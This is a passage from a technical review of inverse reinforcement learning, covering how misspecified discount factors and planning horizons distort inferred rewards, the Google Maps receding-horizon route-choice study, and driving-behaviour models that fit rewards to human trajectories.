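Even a nearly correct model of the demonstrator may lead to a badly wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares rewards by how they rank all policies. The distance between two rewards is 0 if their rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true reward. This holds for optimal, softmax and maximum-entropy demonstrators whenever actions affect what happens next. But assuming the wrong amount of noise in the softmax rule does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the reward.

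We can turn their three-state explanation into a choice between two routes. The direct road has a reward of 0. The bypass has a reward of −1 on its first leg and +2 on its second. A driver with γ = 0.9 values the bypass at −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8.

Suppose an analyst assumes γ = 0.91 and has enough recordings to infer, using the softmax rule, that the driver values the bypass at 0.8. Rewards of −1 and +1.98 fit this value almost exactly, but so do −90.2 and +100, since −90.2 + 0.91 × 100 = 0.8. At the driver's real discount factor of 0.9, these larger rewards give the bypass a value of −90.2 + 90 = −0.2, so a car that used them would take the direct road. If the analyst had assumed 0.9, every pair of rewards that fitted would have favoured the bypass.

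Prior knowledge of the rewards can prevent this. If the analyst knows that the reward on the second leg lies between 0 and 5, every pair that fits gives the bypass a value between 0.75 and 0.8 at the driver's discount factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid their result, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction. Their analysis also considers the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. The theorem does not show that a small error in the discount factor usually causes a large error in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that there is also no guarantee when the assumed transitions are slightly wrong. This matters for driving because simulators only approximate how cars move.

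Even a correct planning model may not be enough to identify the optimal policy. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study demonstrators who discount non-exponentially, including those who ignore rewards beyond a fixed cut-off ("bounded planning"). They prove that the behaviour of such demonstrators generally does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. For example, a driver with h = 1 compares only the immediate rewards of pulling out and staying behind the lorry, and so makes the same choice whether being in the fast lane is worth 1 or 100 units per second. An analyst who knows that h = 1 therefore still can't tell whether a far-sighted driver with the same reward function should overtake.

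### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they start with a negative result. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any assumed model and set of recordings, a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but leads the analyst to a very wrong reward. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at precisely the recorded actions, so it is unlikely to describe a real person.

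Their main result is a bound on the average error:

E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) · D

Here θ* is the list of true reward weights and θ̃ is the list of inferred ones. D measures how much the demonstrator's real action probabilities differ from the ones the model assumes for the true reward. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. If D halves, so does the bound on the squared error.

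The bound requires that only one set of weights fits the data best, and it requires strong log-concavity, which sets the constant κ. Strong log-concavity roughly means that once increasing a weight has made an action less likely, increasing it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues consider this natural for many kinds of behaviour, but give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

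For an error in the discount factor, they prove that

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, R_max = 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound on D is 900. This tells the analyst nothing, because the softmax rule cannot produce a divergence much above 200 in this case. If the analyst assumes 0.91 instead, the bound is 11, and it falls to zero as the assumed value approaches the true one.

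This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the route example violates the condition that only one set of weights fits best. Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues mainly about which conditions are realistic. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems, many rewards fit equally well. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes this distance huge without changing any decision, and a tiny reward is close to its negative even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues accept that their uniqueness condition is strong and that better measures exist. They also warn that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could make the inference catastrophically bad.

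For a driving model with three or four weights, a unique best fit is plausible if the recordings cover varied situations, although Jin and colleagues' results show that the best fit can fail to be unique even with endless recordings. But the encouraging result applies to small errors, and assuming an unlimited horizon for a driver who looks three seconds ahead is a large error.

Hong and colleagues tested their bound in experiments that each had one unknown number to infer. In three small grids, it was the value of reaching a goal, and the demonstrators had a lower discount factor than the model assumed. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with D. In a version of the lunar lander game, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. The researchers recorded ten people, trained a program to imitate them, and used that program as the true human policy. As they moved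 the assumed model from near-optimal play toward the imitator, the error in the inferred position fell. These results are encouraging, but with a single unknown, there is no other weight that could be wrongly adjusted to fit a planning error. The people in the lander experiment also crashed mainly because they misjudged gravity, not because they looked too few steps ahead.

### Rewards that absorb the long run

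An analyst can also assume too short a horizon. In the reward-shaping example, a one-step model with a reward that made pulling out 0.2 better than staying matched the choices of a far-sighted driver with γ = 0.8 and a penalty of 3 for pulling out. An analyst who assumes h = 1 will conclude that this driver enjoys changing lanes, and could not discover the mistake from more recordings of the same situation.

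Then roadworks close the fast lane, leaving only two seconds of faster driving. Pulling out is now worth −3 + 0.8 + 0.64 = −1.56, so the driver will probably stay behind the lorry. The model with h = 1 still favours pulling out, because its reward includes the value the fast lane had on the open road. A change of destination can cause the same failure. A short-horizon model of a commuter may include a reward for being in the exit lane near a junction, and so predict that the commuter will move into that lane even on a day when they are driving past the exit.

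Features that update with the situation can help, as the distances did in MacGlashan and Littman's grid experiment. A driving model could use the distance to the destination in the same way, but this helps only with changes the researcher anticipated.

A main reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions is to use it in a new setting. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a reward inferred from drivers on closed test tracks and used to guide a car on city streets, where both the transitions and the discount factor may differ. A reward that includes long-run value specific to the test track may easily pass if it is tested only on more recordings from that track.

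### Short-sighted drivers can reveal more

A short horizon in the demonstrator can make the reward easier to infer. Suppose the analyst knows that the penalty for pulling out is either 1 or 3. A driver with an unlimited horizon and γ = 0.99 overtakes in both cases, because the gain is 99, so observing this driver doesn't help the analyst determine the penalty. A driver with h = 3 overtakes if the penalty is 1 and stays behind if it is 3, so a single observation is enough to identify it.

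Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in a simulated merging task. The driver wants to move into the right lane, where two other cars travel at 0.8 (in the simulator's units). The reward penalises deviations from a speed of 1.2, distance from the lane centres and closeness to other cars. The simulated drivers were receding-horizon planners with horizons of 3, 5 or 7 steps of 0.1 seconds each, so even the longest covered only 0.7 seconds, far less than the horizons in the lorry examples.

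The researchers told the inference program the exact horizon and tested two methods. One was Bayesian, starting with four equally likely weights for the speed penalty (0.5, 1, 2 and 4) and updating their probabilities after seeing the driver's path. *Log loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the program then gave to the true weight, so lower is better. Giving all four weights equal probability yields a log loss of 1.386, and the *information gain* is the amount by which the program's log loss falls below that.

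The other method was Levine and Koltun's, which estimated all the weights for a driver whose true speed weight was 1. *Cosine similarity* compares the direction of the estimated weights with that of the true weights, and equals 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other. *Normalised return* is the true reward collected by a car that plans with the estimated weights, rescaled so that the best path scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0.

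| Driver's horizon | Log loss | Information gain | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The Bayesian method learned almost nothing from drivers with a horizon of 7. Chan and colleagues explain that these drivers merged between the two cars in much the same way whatever their speed weight. With horizons of 3 and 5, drivers with a large enough speed weight went off the road to pass the car in front, and the others merged.

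The information gain is about what this one difference would provide. Sorting the four weights into two pairs would give 0.693, and separating one weight from the other three would give 0.562. The short-sighted drivers' behavior therefore seems to reveal little more than whether their speed weight was high enough to make them leave the road.

Returns did not always fall as the estimated weights became less accurate. The weights estimated from the 5-step driver were less accurate than those from the 3-step driver but led to better driving. The 7-step driver's weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.350 but still produced a return of 0.856. A reward can evidently be quite wrong and still produce reasonable driving in the situation it came from. The researchers also made the test easier for Levine and Koltun's method by starting its search at the true weights.

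Chan and colleagues found similar effects outside driving. They simulated demonstrators with eight kinds of bias, including optimism, low discount factors and short horizons, on 20 random problems with ten states and two actions. When the program was given the correct model of the bias and enough data, all but one kind of bias made the reward easier to infer, at some strength, than it was from an optimal demonstrator. Other strengths made it harder. They also prove that in some problems optimal behaviour carries no information about the reward, while the behaviour of some other planner would reveal it completely.

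These benefits depend on modeling the demonstrator correctly. When the program treated biased demonstrators as optimal apart from softmax noise, its estimates became much worse, both in the driving task and in the random problems. In some cases they were less accurate than the initial probabilities it had before seeing any demonstrations. In one grid example, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a second one lies beyond its planning horizon. A program that assumes a far-sighted demonstrator infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, although the demonstrator never compared the two.

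An approximate model often recovered much of the loss. In many cases, assuming a short horizon of the wrong length was better than assuming softmax noise alone. The same was true of assuming a low discount factor for a demonstrator who had a short horizon, or a short horizon for one who had a low discount factor. An analyst who suspects that drivers are short-sighted may therefore do better with a rough estimate of the horizon than with a full-horizon model.

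All these demonstrators were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers cannot choose a real person's biases, and cannot check the estimates because they do not know the person's true reward. The experiments show that a short horizon can make behaviour more informative, but not that it does so for real drivers.

### Telling the horizon apart from the reward

Recording the same driver in several environments can help test the assumed horizon. Suppose the driver who never overtakes the lorry comes up behind a tractor shortly before a turning and passes it, gaining 2 units in each of two seconds and nothing afterwards. With h = 3 and no discounting, the penalty for pulling out must be less than 4, consistent with the earlier conclusion that it is more than 2. With an unlimited horizon and γ = 0.99, the penalty must be less than 3.94 here but more than 99 behind the lorry, so this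 model can explain both decisions only by treating one as a random error.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same kind of consistency. Its analysis of imperfect demonstrators assumes that a single reward, close to the true one, explains their behaviour in every environment. Under this assumption, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrators' own behaviour, apart from estimation error. The assumption fails for the driver with h = 3 if the analyst uses the far-sighted model.

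Armstrong and Mindermann's warning still applies, because every combination of decisions is consistent with some planner. Observing the driver in several environments helps only if the analyst assumes that the driver uses the same horizon in all of them. Laboratory evidence that people adjust their planning depth to the problem makes this assumption doubtful.

Environments are most useful if they differ in the future but not in the present. For example, two stretches of motorway have identical traffic for the next five seconds, but a lane closes ten seconds ahead on one of them. A driver who behaves differently on the two stretches is considering something more than five seconds away. Economists often use such comparisons to estimate discount factors, but Abbring and Daljord prove that one comparison generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, not a single one. The method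 in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) needs at least two comparisons to estimate ordinary discounting and present bias together. A model with both a horizon and a discount factor probably needs at least two as well, though neither paper deals with a fixed cut-off.

Only a small part of an ordinary recording contains such comparisons. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on their accuracy. In driving, these would include predictions of decisions made shortly before exits and lane closures. Long stretches of steady following can easily outweigh these decisions in an average score.

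Another approach is to compare demonstrators who want the same things but look different distances ahead. Yao, Doshi-Velez and Engelhardt noted in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2023) that leaving the discount factors unknown enlarges the set of rewards that fit. The longer version by Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) shows how additional demonstrators shrink that set. Each demonstrator adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown for every state. When the assumed discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward that satisfies all the equations.

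In a small test problem with two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors that Yao and colleagues tried fitted the demonstrators' behaviour, each with its own reward. About 40% of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors fitted, in this problem and two others. These tests used the demonstrators' exact action probabilities, which a finite set of recordings can only approximate. One of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms recovered the order of the discount factors but not their exact values.

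The method also assumes that all demonstrators share one reward, but drivers who look different distances ahead may differ in how much they dislike changing lanes. It also needs enough recordings of each person. Steinhardt and Evans point out that short snapshots of many people do not show whether two of them have different plans or are at different stages of the same plan.

A researcher could limit how far ahead a driver can see in a simulator. If hiding everything more than ten seconds ahead doesn't change the driver's behaviour, but hiding everything more than five seconds ahead does, the driver is probably using information from between five and ten seconds ahead. However, people may slow down in fog because they fear what it hides, so a change in behaviour alone would not prove that they had been planning that far ahead.

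The most direct solution is to learn the reward separately. Abbring and Daljord describe a study of mobile phone plans that inferred what customers wanted from their final decisions, when they had no future to consider, and then used their earlier decisions to estimate the discount factor. A simulated drive with a known end could work the same way. With three seconds left, a driver with h = 3 and a driver who plans to the end consider the same future. If the penalty for pulling out is 3, both overtake only when the fast lane gains them more than 1.5 units per second, so the researcher can find the penalty by varying the gain. The researcher then repeats the test with a minute left and a gain of 1 unit per second. The driver who plans to the end expects to gain 59 units and overtakes, while the driver with h = 3 stays behind the lorry.

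## Route choice: the Google Maps study

A typical drive across a city covers about a hundred road segments, too many for a planner that plans only ten segments ahead and ignores everything beyond them. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* introduces Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which avoids this problem. The researchers trained it on trips from Google Maps, in what they believe is the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting. RHIP performed best with a horizon of ten steps, and Kim and colleagues list this result among the evidence for bounded planning horizons. But RHIP's horizon, H, does not limit how far ahead the modelled driver can see.

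### How the method works

Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next one. Turns always succeed, there is no discounting, and no segment has a positive reward. A road's reward does not depend on the destination, so the method can learn from all trips together. For each recorded trip and each guess at the rewards, the program does the following:

1. Find the total reward of the best route to the destination from every segment, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast standard method for shortest paths. Call this total V⁰.
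2. Refine these values with H rounds of the update below.
3. Use the softmax rule to convert the final Q values into a probability for each turn.
4. From every segment of the recorded trip, simulate a driver who chooses turns with these probabilities for H steps and then takes the best route to the destination. Repeat this with the recorded turn as the first step.
5. Adjust the rewards to favour the roads that follow the recorded turn over those that follow the model's own choice.

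The update in step 2 is the countdown recursion given earlier, without discounting and with the soft maximum, log Σ exp Qʰ(s, a), in place of the ordinary maximum. This is a replanning fit because the simulation restarts from every recorded segment.

The earlier example shows what H does. Two of the three equally good routes from A to B share a road out of A. Suppose that road splits at the tenth step. Under V⁰ neither road out of A is better, because the best route along each is equally good. The first update raises the value at the split by log 2, or about 0.69, because there are two equally good ways to continue. Each further update carries this increase one segment back towards A. With H = 9 the increase has not reached the choice at A, so each road gets a probability of 50%, but with H = 10 it has, and the shared road gets 67%. If one branch were 2 units worse than the other, the increase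 would be only 0.13 and the shared road would get 53%.

Now suppose that a slow bridge sixty segments from A makes the lone route 5 units worse. V⁰ already includes this penalty, so even with H = 1 the modelled driver takes that route less than 1% of the time. MacGlashan and Littman's planner would ignore the bridge because it counts nothing beyond its horizon. With H = 0, the modelled driver takes the best route all the way to the destination. The driver knows the best route whatever the value of H, which only sets how far ahead alternative routes affect the choice.

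### Older methods as special cases

Three older methods are special cases of RHIP. With H = 0, RHIP becomes maximum margin planning, a 2006 method for finding rewards under which the recorded route scores higher than every other route by a margin. With H = 1, it becomes Ramachandran and Amir's softmax model, in which the driver compares turns by the best route that follows each one. With unlimited H, it becomes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

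A smaller H saves time because Dijkstra's algorithm is faster than the softmax updates. The usual maximum-entropy algorithm starts with information only at the destination and spreads it by one segment per update, so it needs at least as many updates as there are steps across the network. Starting from V⁰ instead made maximum-entropy training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

An unlimited horizon can also make the calculation break down when routes contain loops. Suppose two loops lead back to the same junction, each with a reward of −c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n loops, and each has its weight multiplied by exp(−cn). The total weight is finite only if 2 exp(−c) is less than 1, so c must be more than 0.69. If c is smaller, the many long routes outweigh the short ones. The researchers prove a general version of this result, and they saw large jumps in the training error when rewards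 came close to zero. A finite H avoids the problem.

### The horizon test

The worldwide road network has 200 million states. The researchers used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from one two-week period, after removing trips with loops, poor GPS quality or unusual length. The average drive covered 9.7 km and 99.5 segments in 13.3 minutes, so ten segments are about a kilometre, or 80 seconds of driving. This conversion is rough because the program merged segments that had only one exit.

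Training a worldwide model takes a lot of computation (the final one took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics chip), so the researchers compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole recorded route. The table gives the percentage of driving routes that each method predicted correctly with four kinds of reward function. The simplest is a weighted sum of road features, and the most flexible combines a neural network with a separate adjustable number for every link in the road network.

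| Reward function | H = 0 | H = 1 | RHIP, intermediate H | Unlimited H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 42.44 | 45.24 | 45.52 | 45.21 |
| Number for each link | 48.53 | 49.00 | 49.26 | 49.22 |
| Neural network | 42.41 | 46.17 | 46.26 | 45.44 |
| Network and link numbers | 46.82 | 49.88 | 50.30 | 50.07 |

An intermediate horizon did best in every row, but the choice of reward function mattered far more. RHIP gained 4.8 percentage points between the first row and the last, whereas its lead over unlimited H in the last row was 0.23 points. Moving from H = 0 to H = 1, which allows for noisy choices, also made a larger difference in every row than any further increase in H. H = 1 did better than unlimited H in two rows and worse in two.

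The researchers' settings include horizons of 2, 10 and 100. The receding-horizon method was most accurate with a horizon of 10, and at that setting it trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. With so few values to compare, the best horizon could easily be 5 or 30.

The 0.23-point lead amounts to about 830 of the 360,000 validation trips in the nine areas. The researchers call it statistically significant, although its p-value of .051 is just above the conventional limit of .05. They use a threshold of .122, which is also the p-value of their result for two-wheelers such as mopeds (55.64% against 55.46%). They describe the test as conservative because it treats the two methods' results as independent, although both methods predicted the same trips. But the test accounts only for chance in the selection of trips, not for variation between training runs. The researchers found no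 significant improvement on a second measure, the overlap between predicted and recorded routes.

A much larger figure, 15.9%, appears in Barnes's (2023) announcement, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*. This figure compares the worldwide RHIP model, which matched 49.58% of driving routes, with a baseline that matched 42.83%. The baseline used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers did not train a worldwide maximum-entropy model, so the figure does not measure the effect of the horizon. They did train a maximum-entropy model for the nine areas, where RHIP beat the hand-tuned baseline by 7.6 points. RHIP's lead over maximum entropy accounts for about 3% of that gain.

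Some of the improvement came from correcting the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive correction for that segment. The correction gives drivers better directions, but it reflects an error in the map rather than a preference among drivers.

### Do drivers plan this way?

The researchers suggest that H = 10 did best because it describes drivers better, since people may consider all routes within some horizon and approximate beyond it. Barnes also writes that people's habit of planning in detail locally and roughly for the long term inspired the method. But beyond the horizon, the modelled driver has the exact best route across the whole city. A computer can find that route with little computation, but it is not the kind of rough plan a person might make. A better test of the hypothesis would replace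 V⁰ with something a driver could plausibly estimate, such as the straight-line distance to the destination.

The accuracy figures also test the modelled driver only indirectly, because the researchers predicted each trip by taking the single best route under the learned rewards, whatever H had been during training. The result therefore shows that training with H = 10 produced slightly better rewards for a program that plans perfectly. Their other measure, the average negative log-likelihood, uses the modelled driver's probabilities, and lower values are better. With the most flexible reward function, it was 2.881 for RHIP, 2.889 for unlimited H and 2.970 for H = 1. RHIP therefore gave the recorded routes a probability only about 0.8% higher on average than unlimited H did.

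A difference this small could have other causes. The maximum-entropy method may have done slightly worse because its training was less stable, and a shorter horizon may reduce overfitting even if it doesn't describe drivers any better.

The biggest difficulty for the psychological reading is the source of the trips, which the researchers took from active navigation mode. According to Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, data collection for turn-by-turn directions begins shortly after the user taps Start. The app therefore proposed a complete route to every driver using these directions. A driver who follows that route is carrying out the app's plan, so the recording reveals little about how far ahead the driver would have planned alone.

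Many drivers follow such proposals. The University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?* (2021) summarises a survey of 237 people in which 46% of app users reported following the suggested route on 80% to 99% of trips, and another 25% on every trip. *The Analysis of drivers' compliance rate in car navigation systems* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2010) analysed about 26,000 route requests to a Korean service and found average compliance of 68% to 73%. Compliance was 75% to 79% on trips under 10 km, which is about the length of the average drive in the Google data.

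But drivers who use a navigation app do not always follow its route. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan. The drivers set out on the recommended route in 56.9% of trips, and only 12 trips had no deviations. Some drivers took their usual route to work and left the app running for traffic updates. The Google recordings probably include both trips that followed the app's route and trips that did not, in unknown proportions. The 43% match with the hand-tuned baseline does not show what those proportions are, because the baseline used historical rather than live traffic, and a single different turn counts as a mismatch.

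An intermediate H might even fit such a mixture best. When a driver leaves the proposed route, the app calculates a new one. Someone who makes a few local choices and otherwise follows the app therefore behaves much like the modelled driver, who chooses noisily for a while and then takes the best route. In that case, the app rather than the driver would be doing the planning beyond the horizon.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review route-choice models in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* and raise the related objection that a platform selects the routes in this study, so those routes may not reveal what the population prefers.

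### Recovering a known horizon

A simulation can at least show whether the method would find the right horizon if drivers did plan as it assumes. *RHIP recovers the demonstrator's planning horizon*, a page of documentation for the econirl software, describes such a simulation on a network of 25 nodes. The simulated travellers planned with softmax updates for one, two or three steps and used exact best-path values beyond that. For each of these three horizons, the program fitted the model with several values of H and compared the resulting choice probabilities with the true ones.

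The correct horizon gave the smallest error in all three cases. For travellers with a horizon of 2, the average difference in probabilities was 0.013 with H = 2, compared with 0.030 with H = 1, 0.018 with H = 3 and 0.042 with unlimited H. econirl's *RHIP* page also reports a second simulation, on 150 nodes, in which the error fell steadily as H increased and was lowest with unlimited H. The method therefore does not automatically favour an intermediate horizon.

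These conditions are favourable because the travellers followed the model exactly, the program had the correct noise level for their choices, and each group supplied 12,000 choices on a very small network. The comparison also used the travellers' true probabilities, which nobody knows for real drivers. The Google result is therefore not enough to support the documentation's conclusion that real drivers "plan within a finite horizon". The documentation also calls H = 0 myopic, although the model at that setting uses the value of the best route all the way to the goal.

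Google cannot release the trips for privacy reasons, so outside researchers cannot repeat the horizon test on them. No one appears to have repeated it on another set of real routes. Kim and colleagues cite the result cautiously, saying that ten steps predict routes "at least as well as" an unlimited horizon. They also point out that RHIP uses the same horizon for every trip, so it cannot show whether the planning horizon varies by driver or junction.

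## Driving studies that fix the horizon in advance

After picking a route, a driver still has to choose a speed, following distance and lane, and most consequences of these choices occur within seconds. Between 2015 and 2021, several groups fitted reward functions to this kind of driving. They all fixed the planning horizon in advance, and only one compared plans of different lengths.

A good fit at a single horizon is weak evidence for that horizon, because the weights can compensate for a wrong one. In the earlier speed example, a driver who looks two steps ahead and gives the shortfall a weight of 1 makes up 60% of the shortfall at every step. So does a driver who looks one step ahead with a weight of 1.5, or one with an unlimited horizon and a weight of 0.9. An analyst who tried only the two-step model would see an excellent fit but couldn't tell that the other two models fit equally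 well.

A study that fits the model at only one horizon can still show that it predicts better than simpler rules. How strongly that result supports the model depends on how hard the test was.

### Five-second plans on a Los Angeles motorway

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) inferred a separate reward function for each of 100 drivers. They used recordings from the public NGSIM data set of a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 during fifteen minutes of morning traffic. Half of the chosen drivers changed lanes.

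In this model, a driver imagines several complete trajectories for the next five seconds, anticipates how other drivers will react, and picks one by the softmax rule. The program generates about 30 candidate trajectories. Each has a final speed within 5 m/s of the current speed and either stays in lane or moves one lane to either side. The reward has features for speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (the rate of change of forward acceleration), the time gaps to the vehicles in front and behind, and any braking the manoeuvre forces on others. Collisions carry a large fixed penalty.

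The measure of fit is the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after five seconds. On driving kept out of training, the error averaged 2.07 m with a separate reward for each driver and 2.68 m with a single shared reward learned from 20 drivers. The intelligent driver model and MOBIL, standard formulas for car-following and lane changes, together had an average error of 4.50 m. Assuming that each car keeps its current velocity gave 4.99 m.

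These figures overstate the advantage of the learned rewards because Huang and colleagues scored their own model on the closest of its three most probable trajectories but allowed each baseline only one. Two candidates whose final speeds differ by 1 m/s end 2.5 m apart, so among three candidates with neighbouring speeds, at least one ends within 1.25 m of any point on a 7.5 m stretch of lane.

The test pieces also overlap with the training pieces. Each driver's recording lasts 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut it into 50 five-second pieces, so consecutive pieces start about a second apart and share about four seconds of driving. They picked 35 pieces at random for training and tested on the other 15. Almost every second of a driver's test data was therefore also in the training data for that driver's reward. The researchers trained the shared reward on only 150 pieces from 20 drivers,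 so it is less exposed to this problem, and it still did better than both baselines.

Unlike a real driver, the modelled driver can also foresee five seconds of traffic almost perfectly, because the surrounding vehicles in the simulation follow their recorded paths unless the driver's manoeuvre forces them to brake. When Huang and colleagues used forecasts instead of the recorded paths, the error with personal rewards rose to 2.32 m.

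They present this sequence of imagining, evaluating and choosing as an account of how people drive, and call it "justifiable and intuitive". Their results do not test this account, because a driver who only reacts to the gap in front could follow a trajectory close to one of the 30 candidates without having imagined any of them. The researchers also did not try other horizons, although they suggest doing so in future work. They caution that their reward only ranks candidate trajectories and may not work as an ordinary reinforcement learning reward.

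### City streets and roundabouts

Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, wanted to tune the planner of a prototype automated car for city streets, a job that experts at Volkswagen had been doing by hand. The planner generates about 4,000 candidate trajectories, picks the best, and plans again when new sensor data arrive. Its reward has 12 features, including acceleration, jerk, distance from the lane centre and the kerb, and a term for places such as zebra crossings. The recordings contain no moving traffic, and the paper does not give the horizon in seconds or the number of drivers.

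On separate test stretches, the researchers measured how far the planner's best trajectory lay from the human's. When they started from the expert's weights, fitting reduced the average distance by 22% on straight roads and 4% on curved ones. When they started from random weights, the reductions were 73% and 43%. However, the expert had tuned one set of weights for driving in general, while the learned weights were specific to straight or curved roads, so some of the improvement may come from specialisation.

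The program replayed the recordings and returned the car to the human's position after every planning cycle, so an error in one plan could not affect the next. In a doctoral thesis, Rosbach describes a successor that uses deep learning to predict a different reward function for each situation.

Wu and colleagues tested their sampling method on recordings of American roundabouts. They kept 83 merges and 33 drives without interaction out of training. The reward features were speed relative to the limit, acceleration in both directions, jerk, and two measures of how close the merging car would come to the other car within a second. The horizon was not a fixed number of seconds, because each candidate trajectory covered the whole recorded stretch.

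The average distance from the real path was 0.21 m for the drives without interaction and 0.07 m for the merges. These errors are not comparable with the much larger ones of Huang and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues' candidates share the recorded start and goal. Their model therefore does not have to predict where the car ends up, which is the only thing Huang and colleagues measured.

The roundabout study is more informative about fitting methods because it used the same features with three of them. Levine and Koltun's method had errors of 0.23 m and 0.14 m. The 2015 single-trajectory method by Kuderer and others, designed to learn individual driving styles, had errors of 0.29 m and 0.14 m and took 30 hours to train on the drives without interaction, compared with six minutes for the sampling method. On roads with a different layout, the sampling method's error without interaction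 rose to 0.74 m. The error of a deep-learning method that learned its own features rose from 3.73 m to 46.7 m, so the hand-chosen features seem to have made the rewards much easier to transfer.

Other researchers have judged the learned reward by how well a car drives with it. In *Approximate Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Vision-based Imitation Learning*, Lee, Vlahov and colleagues (2020) trained a program to imitate driving from camera images and extracted from it a map of the costs of nearby positions. A receding-horizon controller did better in new environments with these maps than with other kinds of cost map. This is evidence that the maps are useful for controlling a car, but it doesn't show that they describe how people plan.

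### Ten seconds against five

A 2018 experiment by Sierra González, Erkent and colleagues, reported in *Modeling Driver Behavior From Demonstrations in Dynamic Environments Using Spatiotemporal Lattices*, comes closest to comparing horizons. They recorded an instrumented car on a French motorway with two lanes in each direction. They used 170 seconds of driving for training and about 150 seconds for testing, divided into scenes averaging ten seconds. The features included lane, time gaps, deviation from the speed limit, acceleration and distance travelled.

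They learned the weights in three ways. Their own method plans each scene from start to finish and accounts for the other vehicles' movement. A simpler method also plans the whole scene but keeps the other vehicles fixed at their starting positions. The third method plans over five-second windows that start every 2.5 seconds, and keeps the other vehicles fixed within each window. The table compares the results with the recorded driving. Path error is a standard measure of the distance between two paths, and lower is better.

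| Training method | Path error | Average speed (m/s) | Time in left lane (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, moving traffic | 0.016 | 32.9 | 59.9 |
| Whole scene, frozen traffic | 0.031 | 30.7 | 36.5 |
| Five-second windows, frozen traffic | 0.145 | 25.0 | 65.8 |
| Recorded driver | – | 31.9 | 51.6 |

The first method's advantage over the windows could come from the moving traffic instead of the longer plan. Comparing the two methods with frozen traffic is fairer, and the longer plan still had a much lower path error, even though the windows used more recent traffic positions.

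This is some evidence against five-second windows, but the planner may explain the result. It chooses among points 50 metres apart along the road. At 30 m/s, a five-second plan contains only three steps, which leaves little room to change lanes and gain from it. A finer grid might have helped the short windows most. The test driving also lasted 150 seconds, so one or two badly predicted scenes could change the averages considerably.

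### A model of the driver inside the car's planner

Another reason an automated car may need a model of human drivers is to predict how they will respond to it. A car that treats other vehicles as moving obstacles may wait a long time for a gap, whereas a human driver would edge into the next lane and expect someone to slow down.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built such a response into the car's planner by approximating the human driver as an optimal planner with a learned reward. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the arrangement as a leader–follower game. The car predicts how the driver would respond to each plan it considers, then picks the plan with the best outcome for itself. Because each prediction involves computing the driver's own plan, a long horizon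 would take a lot of computation.

The car developed some tactics that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. In user studies, the car changed people's driving as it had planned. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, made the modelled driver noisily optimal and let the car estimate the driver's reward during the encounter. The car could also choose its movements to find out whether the driver was attentive.

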